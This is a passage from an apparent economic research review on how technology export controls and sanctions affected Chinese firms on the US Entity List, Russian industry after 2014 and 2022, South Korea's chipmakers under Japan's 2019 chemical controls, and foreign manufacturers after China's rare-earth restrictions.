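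Shrinking assets could therefore explain only part of the increase that Hu and colleagues found. According to Hayakawa and Yang, Hu's team also found a rise in research spending itself, but did not account for how Washington selects companies. Their own study has weaknesses too. The fall in assets was no longer significant when they used the Callaway and Sant'Anna method, and they could follow companies for only one year after listing. They also counted every publicly traded company in a listed group as sanctioned, although the licence requirement does not automatically extend to affiliates. Including companies that could still buy American goods would make any real effect harder to detect. *Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D*, the version published in July 2026, has the same results.

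*The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* uses similar data on publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022 and reports that listing clearly increased both research spending and patent applications, mainly where competition was intense and production costs were high. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang, covers 2010 to 2017 and finds that export controls harmed innovation in the short run but stimulated it in the long run. At first, companies bought lower-quality imports, did less business abroad and had less money for research.

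In *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), the World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found that listing reduced companies' patent applications by 9.9 per cent. The reduction was 14 per cent when they adjusted for patent quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one. They identified 182 listed companies in a worldwide patent database and compared those listed from 2013 onwards with unlisted companies that had similar patent records.

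Companies that had worked with inventors in the United States accounted for the entire decline. After listing, they had fewer American co-inventors on their patents. Companies without such partners showed no decline, and on some measures they filed more patents than before. The companies with the strongest patent records in their industries had smaller declines.

These results suggest that losing American colleagues can hurt a company's research more than losing American goods. However, the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions over trade secrets and economic espionage, ran during some of the same years and may have discouraged Americans from working with any Chinese partner. Cao and colleagues controlled for sector-wide events, but this would not fully remove an effect specific to companies with American partners.

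| Study | Companies and period | Size | Research spending | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of goods controlled in 2007; 2000–2013 | Sales down 3% | Up 49% | Up 41% |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 on the Entity List; 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, assets down 36% | Not studied | Not studied |
| Hu and colleagues | Publicly traded manufacturers; 2013–2022 | Not a main result | Intensity up 16.58% | Little change or a fall |
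| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded companies; 2015–2022 | Assets down 6% | No significant change | Not studied |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 on the Entity List; 2006–2021 | Not studied | Not studied | Down 9.9%, or 14% adjusted for quality |

### Chinese suppliers gain

When a Chinese company can no longer buy an American part, it may turn to a local supplier that it used to reject. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect among domestic suppliers to the companies affected by the 2007 rule. The suppliers' patent applications related to controlled products rose by 361 per cent, but from a low level. Only 2 per cent of suppliers had filed such a patent in an average year, and that share rose by 4.4 percentage points. The suppliers' research spending and their patents on other subjects did not change significantly. One would expect this pattern if suppliers were trying to replace American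 goods.

The weak point is how the researchers identified suppliers. Tax invoices showing who sold to whom were available only from 2014, so the researchers assumed that the same relationships had existed in earlier years. But a company that had learned to make a controlled product by 2013 was more likely to be selling it in 2014, so the method may have missed suppliers that tried to make one and failed.

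Studies of the Entity List nevertheless reach similar results. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025), in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found that the share prices of Chinese suppliers did better than expected in the days around a customer being added to the list. The suppliers' profits later rose, and they also did more research and patenting. The draft is marked "very preliminary", so the results may change. Cao and colleagues used patent citations, rather than sales, to identify which fields the sanctioned fields drew their technology from. Chinese companies in those source fields filed modestly more patents, while companies that built on the sanctioned fields' technology filed fewer.

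Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that unlisted companies importing the same restricted products increased their research too, perhaps because they feared losing access next. If a study includes such companies in its comparison group, it will understate how much the controls increased research at listed companies. If both groups responded equally, it may find no effect at all. Hayakawa and Yang raise this possibility about their own results.

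### Why the results conflict

The studies disagree partly because they cover different restrictions. The 2007 rule affected thousands of ordinary importers, which lost certain inputs but kept their customers, their foreign partners and most of their American supplies. With sales almost intact, they could afford more research. A company on the Entity List may lose its customers, foreign partners and American supplies all at once. A 3 per cent fall in sales for firms affected by the 2007 rule is therefore consistent with a 58 per cent fall for firms on the Entity List.

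The technologies also differed. The products controlled in 2007 included machine tools, bearings and navigation instruments, and Liu and colleagues had to use customs categories so broad that they also covered ordinary headphones and lamps. Many companies listed after 2018 needed advanced chips or specialised software, which are much harder to replace. A finding that Chinese manufacturers coped with the loss of some machine tools is therefore little help in judging whether SMIC can manage without EUV lithography.

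Studies of the 2007 rule also had six years to observe a response, while Hayakawa and Yang had one. Research spending takes time to produce patents, and longer to produce products. Albertson and colleagues found that listed companies' intangible assets, which include patents and licences, began to recover in the fourth and fifth years, and they suspect this was due to new patents. But revenue kept falling, so the difference in observation periods alone does not explain why the studies' findings differ.

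Patent counts are also hard to interpret. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) points out that they reflect commercial strategy, export plans, government incentives and the design of the patent system, as well as inventive activity. A company that loses its foreign markets has less reason to seek patents abroad, even if its engineers are as productive as before. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese patents have become narrower and less innovative over time, so a rise in applications may exaggerate the rise in useful inventions.

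Liu and colleagues counted both invention patents and utility models, a type of patent with a lower standard. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents and left out filings from before China's 2006 patent reform, because the reform could distort comparisons over time. The 2007 study spans that reform. Electrical goods were the largest group of controlled products, so if the reform encouraged electronics companies to file more patents than other companies, the study's results could partly reflect the reform. However, the number of invention patents that the authorities later granted also rose, so the increase that Liu and colleagues found was not only in weak applications.

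State support also affects the results. Hayakawa and Yang found that government subsidies to listed companies rose by about 23 per cent. The increase went to companies whose licence applications BIS presumed it would deny, while those with a chance of getting a licence built up their inventories instead. Hu and colleagues also attribute part of the rise in research intensity to subsidies. The effect of listing measured in these studies therefore combines the effects of American controls and Chinese aid. Measuring them together is reasonable if Beijing always responds this way, but a subsidy that sustains research at a listed company may reduce it at another company that would otherwise have received the money. Hayakawa and Yang doubt that Beijing can afford to keep paying as the list grows.

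The hardest problem is that the US government does not choose which companies to list at random. More productive and more heavily subsidised companies are more likely to be listed, according to Hayakawa and Yang, and listed companies filed far more patents than others even before listing. Matching can correct for differences that appear in company records, but not for what only the US government knew. If officials listed a company because intelligence suggested it was close to a breakthrough, its later patents would look like a response to the listing. This bias would make the controls appear to stimulate innovation more than they did.

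### Size, research effort and technological level

The strongest evidence is that being put on the Entity List makes a company smaller. Albertson and colleagues found a revenue loss too large to dismiss as chance. It is not known how much the company's whole business group shrinks, or how many listed companies closed. Controls on particular products seem to shrink the companies that import them much less.

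Research effort has held up better than sales. Apart from the short-run decline that Yu and colleagues describe, the studies of research spending find either no significant change or an increase. The evidence for an increase is strongest for companies that lost access to particular goods and for suppliers that might make substitutes. For companies on the Entity List, the results depend too much on the choice of method to support a firm conclusion. Even a real increase would not necessarily benefit China, because some of the money, as at Huawei, may go to recreating parts that companies used to buy, and the new parts may be worse.

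None of these studies measures technological level directly, by testing the speed of a chip or the precision of a machine tool. The fall in citations that Cao and colleagues found suggests lower quality among companies with American partners, but citations only roughly indicate how advanced a technology is. Liu and colleagues do not establish whether the extra research they found led to lasting technological improvement.

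Averages may also hide severe damage in a few fields. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, tracked cross-border patent applications in about 39,000 narrowly defined fields between 2015 and 2020. American restrictions and the wider dispute had no significant effect overall, but applications fell sharply in a few fields, which tended to rely heavily on basic science and be ones where China was already close to the United States. Cao and colleagues found that listed companies in sectors close to the American level lost fewer patents than others. Both findings can be true, since restrictions may interrupt the exchange of knowledge most in the fields where Chinese companies are best able to continue without it.

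China's reliance on American science has declined. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents with the same phrases in earlier research papers from around the world. In 2000, Chinese papers accounted for 1 per cent of the matches and American papers for 32 per cent. China overtook the United States in 2021, and by 2025 the Chinese share was 26 per cent and the American share 17 per cent. Among strategic fields, American papers still had a small lead only in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

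A shared phrase does not prove that the inventor used a particular paper. China also publishes far more research than it did in 2000, which would raise its share of matches even if inventors' reading habits had not changed. Chen and Esposito partly address this by tracing where each phrase first appeared. Among ideas less than ten years old, the share that originated in China rose from 7 to 46 per cent, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Among older ideas, 41 per cent still came from the United States and only 3 per cent from China.

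They conclude that restricting access to American science is losing its effect. Their data do not show whether export controls hastened the change, because China was also spending much more on its own science. The conclusion also does not extend to controls on equipment. No government can withdraw the older American ideas already in print, but a company whose patents rest entirely on Chinese research may still need a foreign machine to make its product.

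## What did Russia lose when foreign suppliers withdrew?

Western governments restricted Russia's access to technology twice, narrowly after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and far more broadly after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2022 Russian companies lost suppliers in 35 countries, whereas the Chinese companies in the statistical studies lost American supplies but could usually still buy from other countries. Many of Russia's suppliers left within a few months, and some left although no government had told them to.

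### The restrictions of 2014

In the summer of 2014, the United States and the European Union restricted sales of dual-use goods to the Russian military and of equipment for deepwater, Arctic and shale oil projects. They also cut several state-owned banks and energy companies off from long-term Western loans. ExxonMobil had to abandon an Arctic project with the state oil company Rosneft just as their first well struck oil. But most Russian factories could still buy what they wanted, and the oil restrictions threatened future fields more than existing ones. The economy weakened, but Ahn and Ludema (2017) note in *The Sword and the Shield* that most early studies attributed this mainly to the falling price of oil.

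The sanctions on Crimea itself went much further. In December 2014, President Obama signed an order barring Americans from supplying goods, services or technology to the peninsula. Global Voices' *Crimean IT Industry Wilts Under Western Sanctions* (2015) reports that Apple closed Crimean developers' accounts and stopped downloads from its app store, while Google withdrew its own store and advertising accounts but left Gmail, search and maps running. PayPal left in January 2015, after Visa and MasterCard. The games company Blizzard told players that it was "legally required" to suspend their accounts, The Moscow Times (2015) reported.

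Crimean residents could get back into the app stores by changing the location in their profiles. Software developers were hit much harder, because nearly all of them worked for American or European clients. They could leave Crimea, move their work to servers elsewhere or disguise their location. One local entrepreneur said the industry was dying, while another developer thought most people had barely noticed the loss of internet services at a time when prices had doubled or tripled. A few interviews from the first weeks can't establish how many developers left, or how many would have left after the annexation anyway.

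In May 2015 the US government softened the ban by allowing American companies to offer free online communication services in Crimea, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Social Networks, Blogs Allowed Back Into Crimea* (2015). New America's *Protecting the Free Flow of Information in Crimea Under U.S. Sanctions* had pointed out that the first exemptions covered telephone calls and post but not the internet services that had largely replaced them.

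### Did sanctioned companies shrink or grow?

Economists who studied the companies named in Western sanctions after 2014 reached opposite results. Ahn and Ludema (2019), in *The sword and the shield*, found that sanctioned companies lost revenue, assets and staff compared with similar companies. Ahn's presentation of the same research put the losses at a quarter of revenue, half of asset value and a third of employment. But Nigmatulina (2022), in *Sanctions and misallocation. How sanctioned firms won and Russia lost*, found that sanctioned companies gained 21 per cent in revenue and 35 per cent in capital relative to others.

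The two studies covered different companies. Ahn and Ludema followed targets around the world, including foreign businesses owned by Russians whose assets Western governments had frozen. Nigmatulina used data on more than 600,000 companies in Russia, where the state could protect the ones it considered important. Sanctioned companies received more government contracts and credit, and the state-owned ones also received more subsidies. Ahn and Ludema found signs of the same protection, since companies that Moscow had classed as "strategic" before the sanctions did better than the rest.

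Other companies and taxpayers bore the cost. The sanctioned companies already had more capital than they could use well, so giving them more made the economy less productive, by 0.33 per cent on one of Nigmatulina's calculations and up to 1 per cent on another. These companies are also being compared with others, so they can appear to gain because their rivals are doing worse. *The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions* (Keerati) found that the measures stopped sanctioned companies' new foreign borrowing but left them stronger relative to unsanctioned ones. Research described by the University of Florida (2023) found that sanctioned companies lost revenue and jobs at first, but the effect faded.

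This evidence shows that a government can shield a limited number of favoured companies, much as Beijing did when it raised subsidies to companies on the Entity List. It does not isolate the effect of losing technology, because the named companies also lost loans and business partners.

### Bans and voluntary departures in 2022

By the end of 2023 the EU had restricted 2,795 of 9,758 categories of goods, which had made up 40 per cent of its exports to Russia. More than 1,000 companies also chose to suspend their business there. A departure that no government ordered or pressed for is not strictly a technology cut-off, but Russian customers still lost the product. Voluntary departures are also hard to separate from forced ones, because some companies left when they expected a ban or could no longer get paid.

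*Reducing trade with Russia* (de Lucio, Mínguez and colleagues, 2026) uses Spanish customs records to separate the effects of export bans from those of voluntary suspensions. It compares sanctioned products with unsanctioned ones, and companies that had announced a suspension with companies that had not. Exports of sanctioned products fell by 64 per cent relative to other products. Companies that suspended business stopped almost all exports to Russia. Overall, the bans reduced Spanish exports to Russia by 10 per cent and the voluntary suspensions by another 20 per cent. The departing companies stopped sending 634 products that the EU had not banned.

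The proportions were probably different for countries that sold Russia more machinery. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany banned goods that made up about $25 billion of its 2021 exports to Russia and left only $7 billion untouched, so German companies had much less to withdraw voluntarily.

### What customs records and company accounts show

Egorov and colleagues listed about 72,000 banned combinations of product and supplying country, such as a particular type of bearing from Germany. These had made up 36 per cent of Russia's imports by value. The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare them with combinations that remained legal, adjusting for anything that affected a whole product or a whole supplying country. Imports of the banned combinations fell by an average of 55 per cent relative to the legal ones. The gap grew from 32 per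 cent in the second quarter of 2022 to 72 per cent by the end of 2023.

Countries on good terms with Moscow, including China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, replaced part of the lost supply. Their shipments of sanctioned products to Russia rose by 138 per cent on average. Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, which makes it possible to tell a Turkish machine from a German one sent through Turkey. Nearly all the increase was in goods made outside the country that shipped them, and about two-thirds of the increase came originally from countries that had imposed sanctions. Total imports of sanctioned products by all routes still fell by 27 per cent. A second method, based on the month each product was first banned, gave a fall of about 18 per cent.

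Of the more than 2 million Russian companies whose accounts were included in the study, about 2.5 per cent had imported something before the war that later came under a ban. Revenue at these companies fell by about 13 per cent relative to the others and did not recover in 2023. Companies in science and technology lost nearly 18 per cent. Customers of the affected companies also lost about half as much as the companies themselves, and their suppliers lost about a quarter as much.

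These losses are several times larger than the 3 per cent fall in sales among Chinese importers after the American rule of 2007, but only one country imposed that rule, and it did not restrict civilian trade. After 2014, the Russian state rescued affected companies with orders. This time it did not, and the value of the government contracts they won fell by 31 per cent.

The 13 per cent figure probably reflects more than the bans. A company that used to buy banned German machines was also more likely to have German suppliers that left voluntarily, or Western banks that stopped handling its payments. Egorov and colleagues adjusted for industry and for whether a company imported at all, but an importer that had always bought from China would not have had these problems. The figure is therefore better evidence of the harm from losing Western suppliers for any reason than of the effect of the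 bans alone. It is also weaker evidence about arms makers, because Russian law lets companies withhold accounts that might reveal state secrets.

### Cars

Russian plants made about 1.4 million passenger cars in 2021 and about 450,000 in 2022. Foreign carmakers had owned or supplied most of these plants, and they stopped production mainly by choice. Renault, which controlled the Lada maker AvtoVAZ, gave up its stake for a symbolic sum in May 2022. The government relaxed its safety and emissions rules, and in June AvtoVAZ began making a simplified Lada Granta without airbags, anti-lock brakes or electronic stability control. Weak demand could explain lower output, but the missing equipment points to a shortage of parts. AvtoVAZ restored equipment later as it found new suppliers.

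Car production has partly recovered. The state statistics agency counted 598,000 passenger cars in the first nine months of 2026, 16 per cent more than a year earlier (За рулем, *Выпуск легковых авто в России за девять месяцев вырос на 16%*). The industry ministry, which uses the carmakers' own data, counted nearly 660,000 (Коммерсантъ, *Алиханов*, 2026). At either pace, full-year production would reach only about 60 per cent of its 2021 level.

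Many of these cars are Chinese models, some assembled in factories that Western companies left. Buyers pay a large premium for Chinese brands, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says Chinese Cars Are Cheap* (2026). The Moscow Times' *BMW Warns of Unauthorized Production of 'Pirated' Cars in Russia* (2026) reports BMW's complaint that its former Russian partner is still assembling cars under the BMW name without permission.

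The shortfall since 2021 can't all be due to missing parts, because money now limits the industry too. Коммерсантъ's *Глава АвтоВАЗа* (2026) reported in November that AvtoVAZ had planned to make 400,000 Ladas in 2026 but had revised the plan several times as the market changed, though its chief executive still expected to beat the 2025 figure. The state's 50 billion roubles for subsidised car loans and leasing ran out in September, and pressure from military spending left no more for the rest of the year, according to The Moscow Times' *AvtoVAZ Output, Sales Could Fall Up to 25%* (2026). New-car sales in October were 20 per cent lower than a year before, which Ведомости's *Продажи новых легковых автомобилей в октябре упали на 20%* (2026) attributes to the end of this support and unusually high sales in October 2025.

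### Airliners

In 2022 Western governments banned sales of aircraft and parts to Russia, Airbus and Boeing ended technical support, and foreign leasing companies demanded the return of about 500 aircraft, most of which Russia kept. Russian airlines carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and 111 million again in 2024. The temporary drop is poor evidence of a parts shortage, because Russia had also closed airports near Ukraine and many countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft.

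Russian airlines stripped parts from idle aircraft and bought others through intermediaries. Customs records show that more than $1 billion of parts reached them between May 2022 and the middle of 2023. Aeroflot, the national airline, sent an Airbus to Iran for maintenance. Modern engines were harder to keep running because they need specialised overhauls, and the airline S7 had to ground many of its newest Airbuses.

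Aeroflot also lost its booking system, supplied by the American company Sabre, and moved to a Russian one in late 2022. Replacing aircraft is much harder. The government's 2022 plan called for about 1,000 domestic airliners by 2030, but deliveries of the MC-21, the main model, did not start in 2024 as planned because engineers first had to replace its foreign engines and systems. Russia's aircraft industry is much larger than Iran's, but its airlines, like Iran's, may end up flying older aircraft for longer and paying more to maintain them.

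### Chips for weapons

Rerouting worked best for the components that Moscow wanted most. Egorov and colleagues found no significant fall in imports of the sanctioned parts that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified as critical to Russian weapons, and if anything their value rose. Demand from arms makers was rising fast, so Russia might have bought even more without the bans. Companies with military contracts still lost about as much revenue as other affected companies.

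Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that the prices China charged Russia for controlled goods rose by 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 per cent for the same kinds of goods sold elsewhere. Some of the increase may reflect a shift to better products. Across all sanctioned products, however, Egorov and colleagues found no unusual rise in value per kilogram up to the end of 2023. The findings may differ because ordinary manufacturers switched to cheaper versions while arms makers paid whatever intermediaries asked.

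An arms maker can often afford an 87 per cent mark-up on controlled components. If they account for 10 per cent of a missile's cost, the mark-up makes the missile less than 9 per cent more expensive. It also gives intermediaries a reason to keep trading. Re: Russia argues that when only some countries impose sanctions, the others have more to gain from dealing with the target than before.

### Business software

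In March 2022 the software companies SAP, Oracle and Microsoft stopped new sales in Russia, and in April SAP announced that it would leave the country. Large manufacturers used SAP's programs to run their accounts, purchasing and production. Few stopped operating, because many ran the software on their own computers under permanent licences. They lost updates and technical support first. Customers who rented cloud services were at greater risk of losing access to the software itself.

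Government bans came later. In December 2023 the EU banned supplying Russian companies with software for business management, industrial design and manufacturing, with a transition period until 20 March 2024. Microsoft then told Russian business customers that it would cut off their access to dozens of cloud products. American restrictions on cloud services and support for similar software took effect in September 2024. In 2025 such rules also affected Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Rosneft.

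After the suppliers left and the bans took effect, Russian companies kept using the software they had already installed. They hired local engineers to maintain it and obtained more copies without the owners' permission. In 2022 the government considered lifting penalties for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. These workarounds delayed the need to replace the software, but companies still went without the suppliers' updates and support.

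The Russian government had started favouring domestic software well before the invasion. Since 2016, government bodies have had to buy programs from an official register unless they can justify a foreign one. In March 2022, President Putin barred state customers from buying foreign software for critical infrastructure without approval and ordered them to stop using it there from January 2025. Many were not ready, and by 2025 officials were discussing deadlines as late as 2028.

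Replacement has gone furthest in accounting, operating systems and databases. The Russian company 1C already dominated accounting software. The Astra Linux operating system and the Postgres Pro database are built on open-source programs, whose published code a foreign supplier can't take back. Revenue at Astra's parent company more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. But an office can buy a Russian operating system to satisfy the rules and keep using Windows, which still ran on most Russian desktop computers in 2025.

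The systems that run large factories and the programs used to design complex machines are harder to replace. An engine maker has years of drawings and calculations stored in the old program's format, and its suppliers may use the same program. Nobody has measured well how much output Russia has lost as a result. Customs records, which Egorov and colleagues used, don't cover downloads or cloud subscriptions.

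### Lost technology, war or money?

Russia's economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and grew by about 4 per cent in each of the next two years. This growth is compatible with large losses, though critics of sanctions often cite it as proof that sanctions failed. If the companies that had imported banned goods accounted for 30 per cent of all business revenue, a 13 per cent fall in their revenue would reduce the total by about 4 per cent, and higher military spending could offset a loss of that size.

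The war also did damage unrelated to foreign technology. The army and the arms factories took workers from other employers, hundreds of thousands of people emigrated, and unemployment fell below 3 per cent. The central bank raised its interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024, which made cars and new machines much harder to finance. Difference-in-differences removes these effects only where they hit both groups of companies equally. Technology companies probably lost more staff to emigration than most, so the departure of engineers may explain part of their 18 per cent loss. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

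In a survey of more than 1,800 Russian companies by Simachev and colleagues, which Egorov and colleagues cite, nearly two-thirds reported harm from sanctions in the first year of the war. Only 30 per cent had difficulty importing the goods and services they needed, and 17 per cent had trouble importing or servicing essential machinery. Many of the companies that reported harm must therefore have suffered in other ways, such as losing foreign customers.

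The loss of foreign suppliers best explains the collapse in car production in 2022 and much of the decline in 2022 and 2023 among companies that had relied on Western goods. It explains less of the later problems. By 2026 carmakers had found other parts but lacked buyers, and interest rates and the state budget contributed more to that weak demand than the loss of suppliers did. Worse machines and delayed aircraft may still be holding productivity down, but the company data that could measure this end in 2023.

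## What happened when Japan and China withheld supplies?

Russia lost suppliers in 35 countries at once, but a single country can disrupt a foreign industry if it controls a product that industry needs. Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, although both countries are American allies. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, and in 2025 it blocked shipments of cheap car chips made by Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner.

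### Japan's three chemicals

In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had forced to work in the 1940s, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan maintained that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. Kim (2024) treats the export controls of July 2019 as Japan's response to the ruling, but Japan's trade ministry said it imposed them because it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods.

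The controls covered hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits on them; and fluorinated polyimide, a material for phone screens. Exporters could previously make many shipments under one bulk licence, but from 4 July they had to apply for each contract separately. The Korea Economic Institute's *Disrupting Supply Chains* stresses that this was not a ban, though it carried the threat of one.

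*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2024) used difference-in-differences to compare Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports to other countries and of related products. It found that hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell by 96.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2019, while the 2023 version of the study put the fall at 87.9 per cent. Japanese customs figures also show that these exports nearly stopped. Shipments in December 2019 were 794 tonnes, 838 times November's total, which was therefore less than one tonne (Kwon, *Japan's Exports of Hydrogen Fluoride to Korea Soared 838 Times*).

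Exports of the other two chemicals did not clearly fall. The table combines these estimates with Korean trade figures from Asia Economy's *Resolving Supply Uncertainty of Photoresists with 70% Dependency Rate*.

| Chemical | Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2019 | Japan's share, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | Down 96.8% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
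| Photoresist | No clear change | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | No clear change | 42.9% | 33.3% |

The photoresist figures are a poor guide to trade in the type Japan controlled, because the new rule applied only to photoresist for EUV lithography, which makes up less than 1 per cent of the customs category by weight. Korean imports of photoresist from Belgium are more informative. They rose to about ten times their expected value in the third quarter of 2019, mostly because the price per kilogram jumped, which suggests that Korean chipmakers had begun buying the expensive EUV type there. Samsung's reported supplier was a Belgian joint venture part-owned by JSR, a Japanese company.

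### Did South Korea's chip industry suffer?

A year after Japan's controls began, Asia Economy's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reported no serious harm to Korean production. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea's chip exports fell relative to its other exports in the last quarter of 2019. But world demand for memory chips, the country's main chip product, was weak at the time, and they call the result inconclusive.

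They also estimate that Korean imports of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Germany fell by more than 97 per cent in the third quarter. They suggest that companies postponed deliveries for lack of the chemicals to run the machines, but the weak memory market would have been a reason to postpone anyway.

The clearest loser was a Japanese supplier. Sales at Stella Chemifa, which makes hydrogen fluoride, fell by 21 per cent in the third quarter of 2019 from a year earlier, and its operating profit fell by 88 per cent, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*

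### Why Japan lost one market and kept the other

The South Korean government responded with subsidies and a plan to produce more materials, parts and equipment at home. Soulbrain, a chemical company with funding from Samsung, completed a plant for high-purity liquid hydrogen fluoride in early 2020. SK Materials began mass-producing hydrogen fluoride gas a few months later. In 2022 South Korea imported $8.3 million of chipmaking hydrogen fluoride from Japan, 87.6 per cent less than in 2018.

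Korean chipmakers could have started testing substitutes earlier. Mizuho Bank's research department (2023) writes that they must have known about the risk at least since the 2011 earthquake interrupted Japanese supplies. But testing meant stopping a running production line, and Japanese imports were the most efficient choice. The controls gave the chipmakers a reason to accept that interruption.

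Japan returned the three chemicals to bulk licensing on 23 March 2023, after relations between the two governments had improved, and South Korea agreed to withdraw its complaint to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Mizuho did not expect the lost hydrogen fluoride sales to come back. Chipmakers dislike changing a material that works, and this reluctance now protected the Korean suppliers. However, SemiMedia's *South Korea pushes semiconductor material self-sufficiency, but key gaps remain* (2025) reports that Japan still dominates the dry form of hydrogen fluoride, which the most advanced chips require.

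Photoresist was harder to replace. A Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, reached mass production only at the end of 2022. According to SemiMedia, Japan's share of Korean photoresist imports fell from 93.2 per cent in 2018 to 65.4 per cent in 2024. The 2018 share is 88 per cent in the customs data in Makioka and Zhang's study, so SemiMedia's 2024 figure may not be comparable with those in the table.

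Import shares also count where a chemical was made, not who owns the factory, so photoresist from JSR's Belgian venture counts as Belgian. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo (TOK), another Japanese supplier, began making EUV photoresist in South Korea in 2021. It finished a new materials plant there in September 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Japanese companies still hold 97 per cent of the EUV photoresist market, according to SemiMedia. South Korea has therefore reduced its dependence on shipments from Japan more than its dependence on Japanese companies. That still gives some protection, because Japanese officials cannot hold up a finished chemical at the border if it is made in South Korea.

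### China's rare earths in 2010

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in products such as magnets, catalysts and batteries. In 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, citing illegal mining and pollution. *Systemic Trade Risk Suppresses Comparative Advantage in Rare Earth Dependent Industries* (2025) puts the cut for the whole year at 40 per cent, from nearly 50,000 tonnes to about 30,000.

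On 7 September a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard boats near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained the captain. Newspapers soon reported that China had stopped all shipments of rare earths to Japan. Japan released the captain on 24 September, but Japanese importers complained of delays at Chinese ports until about November.

The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, who examined Japanese trade data in 2013, found no clear sign of a general halt. The July quota cut would also have reduced shipments late in the year even without a dispute. Chinese customs officers probably held up cargoes for Japan, but a complete two-month embargo is unproven.

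The effects of the quotas and export taxes, which applied to every foreign buyer, are much easier to document. Prices rose tenfold for some elements and 45-fold for cerium, and peaked in the second half of 2011. Some companies had stocks but would not release them for fear of running out. The United States challenged the measures at the WTO in March 2012, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada. They won in 2014, and China removed its quotas in 2015.

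New mines came too late to help much. The Australian company Lynas began production at its Malaysian plant in 2013, but had planned it before the crisis. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened, closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and restarted in 2018. By 2020 it supplied around 15 per cent of the world's rare-earth oxide, although most of its concentrate still went to China for processing.

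Manufacturers had more success in reducing their use of rare earths. As early as 2010, Toyota, Honda, Hitachi and other companies announced work on products with little or no rare-earth content. Daesung Electric, a Korean company, patented a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and cited the price rise as the reason in its patent.

### Did the restrictions help foreign manufacturers?

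Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found that China's rare earth restrictions led to more innovation and faster export growth in foreign industries that depended on these elements. They measured how much of five common rare earths each manufacturing industry used, directly and through its suppliers, and gave more weight to elements that are hard to replace, such as the dysprosium in motor magnets. They then used difference-in-differences to compare industries more and less sensitive to the shortage, before and after 2010, in the 50 largest economies.

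To measure innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents that mentioned rare earths. They used a language model to assign each one to an industry and identify those that used the elements more efficiently or replaced them. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more sensitive than average had 7.4 per cent more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points faster a year, which would add up to about 3 per cent over eight years. The increase in exports came mostly from larger quantities, not higher prices. Sensitive industries inside China, which still had plentiful supplies, showed no significant change in patents or export growth.

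Rare earths go into batteries, electric motors and wind turbines, so demand for green technology could have produced the same pattern. Alfaro and colleagues adjusted for subsidies, foreign demand and each industry's total patenting. They also compared each industry with its Chinese counterpart, which should remove worldwide trends. Foreign industries still did better. Patenting fell back after 2015, when the restrictions ended, which fits a response to scarcity better than a lasting green boom. The evidence is weaker for individual countries. The export effect in the United States was small and could easily be due to chance, while the effects in Europe and Japan were larger.

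The estimates compare industries with one another, so even if they are right, an industry that used many rare earths could have outgrown the rest of the economy while the country as a whole lost. In Alfaro and colleagues' model, other countries would have suffered considerable losses if technology had stayed fixed. Innovation removed almost all of these losses, but the model does not imply that the restrictions made other countries richer. The findings resemble those of Liu and colleagues on Chinese importers, which also did more research and kept up their sales after the American rule of 2007.

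### Nexperia and the car factories

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, that cars need in large numbers. It produced wafers in Europe, and before the dispute about 70 per cent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that cut the wafers into chips and packaged them. The Chinese electronics company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2018, according to S&P Global (2025). The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to subsidiaries such as Nexperia.

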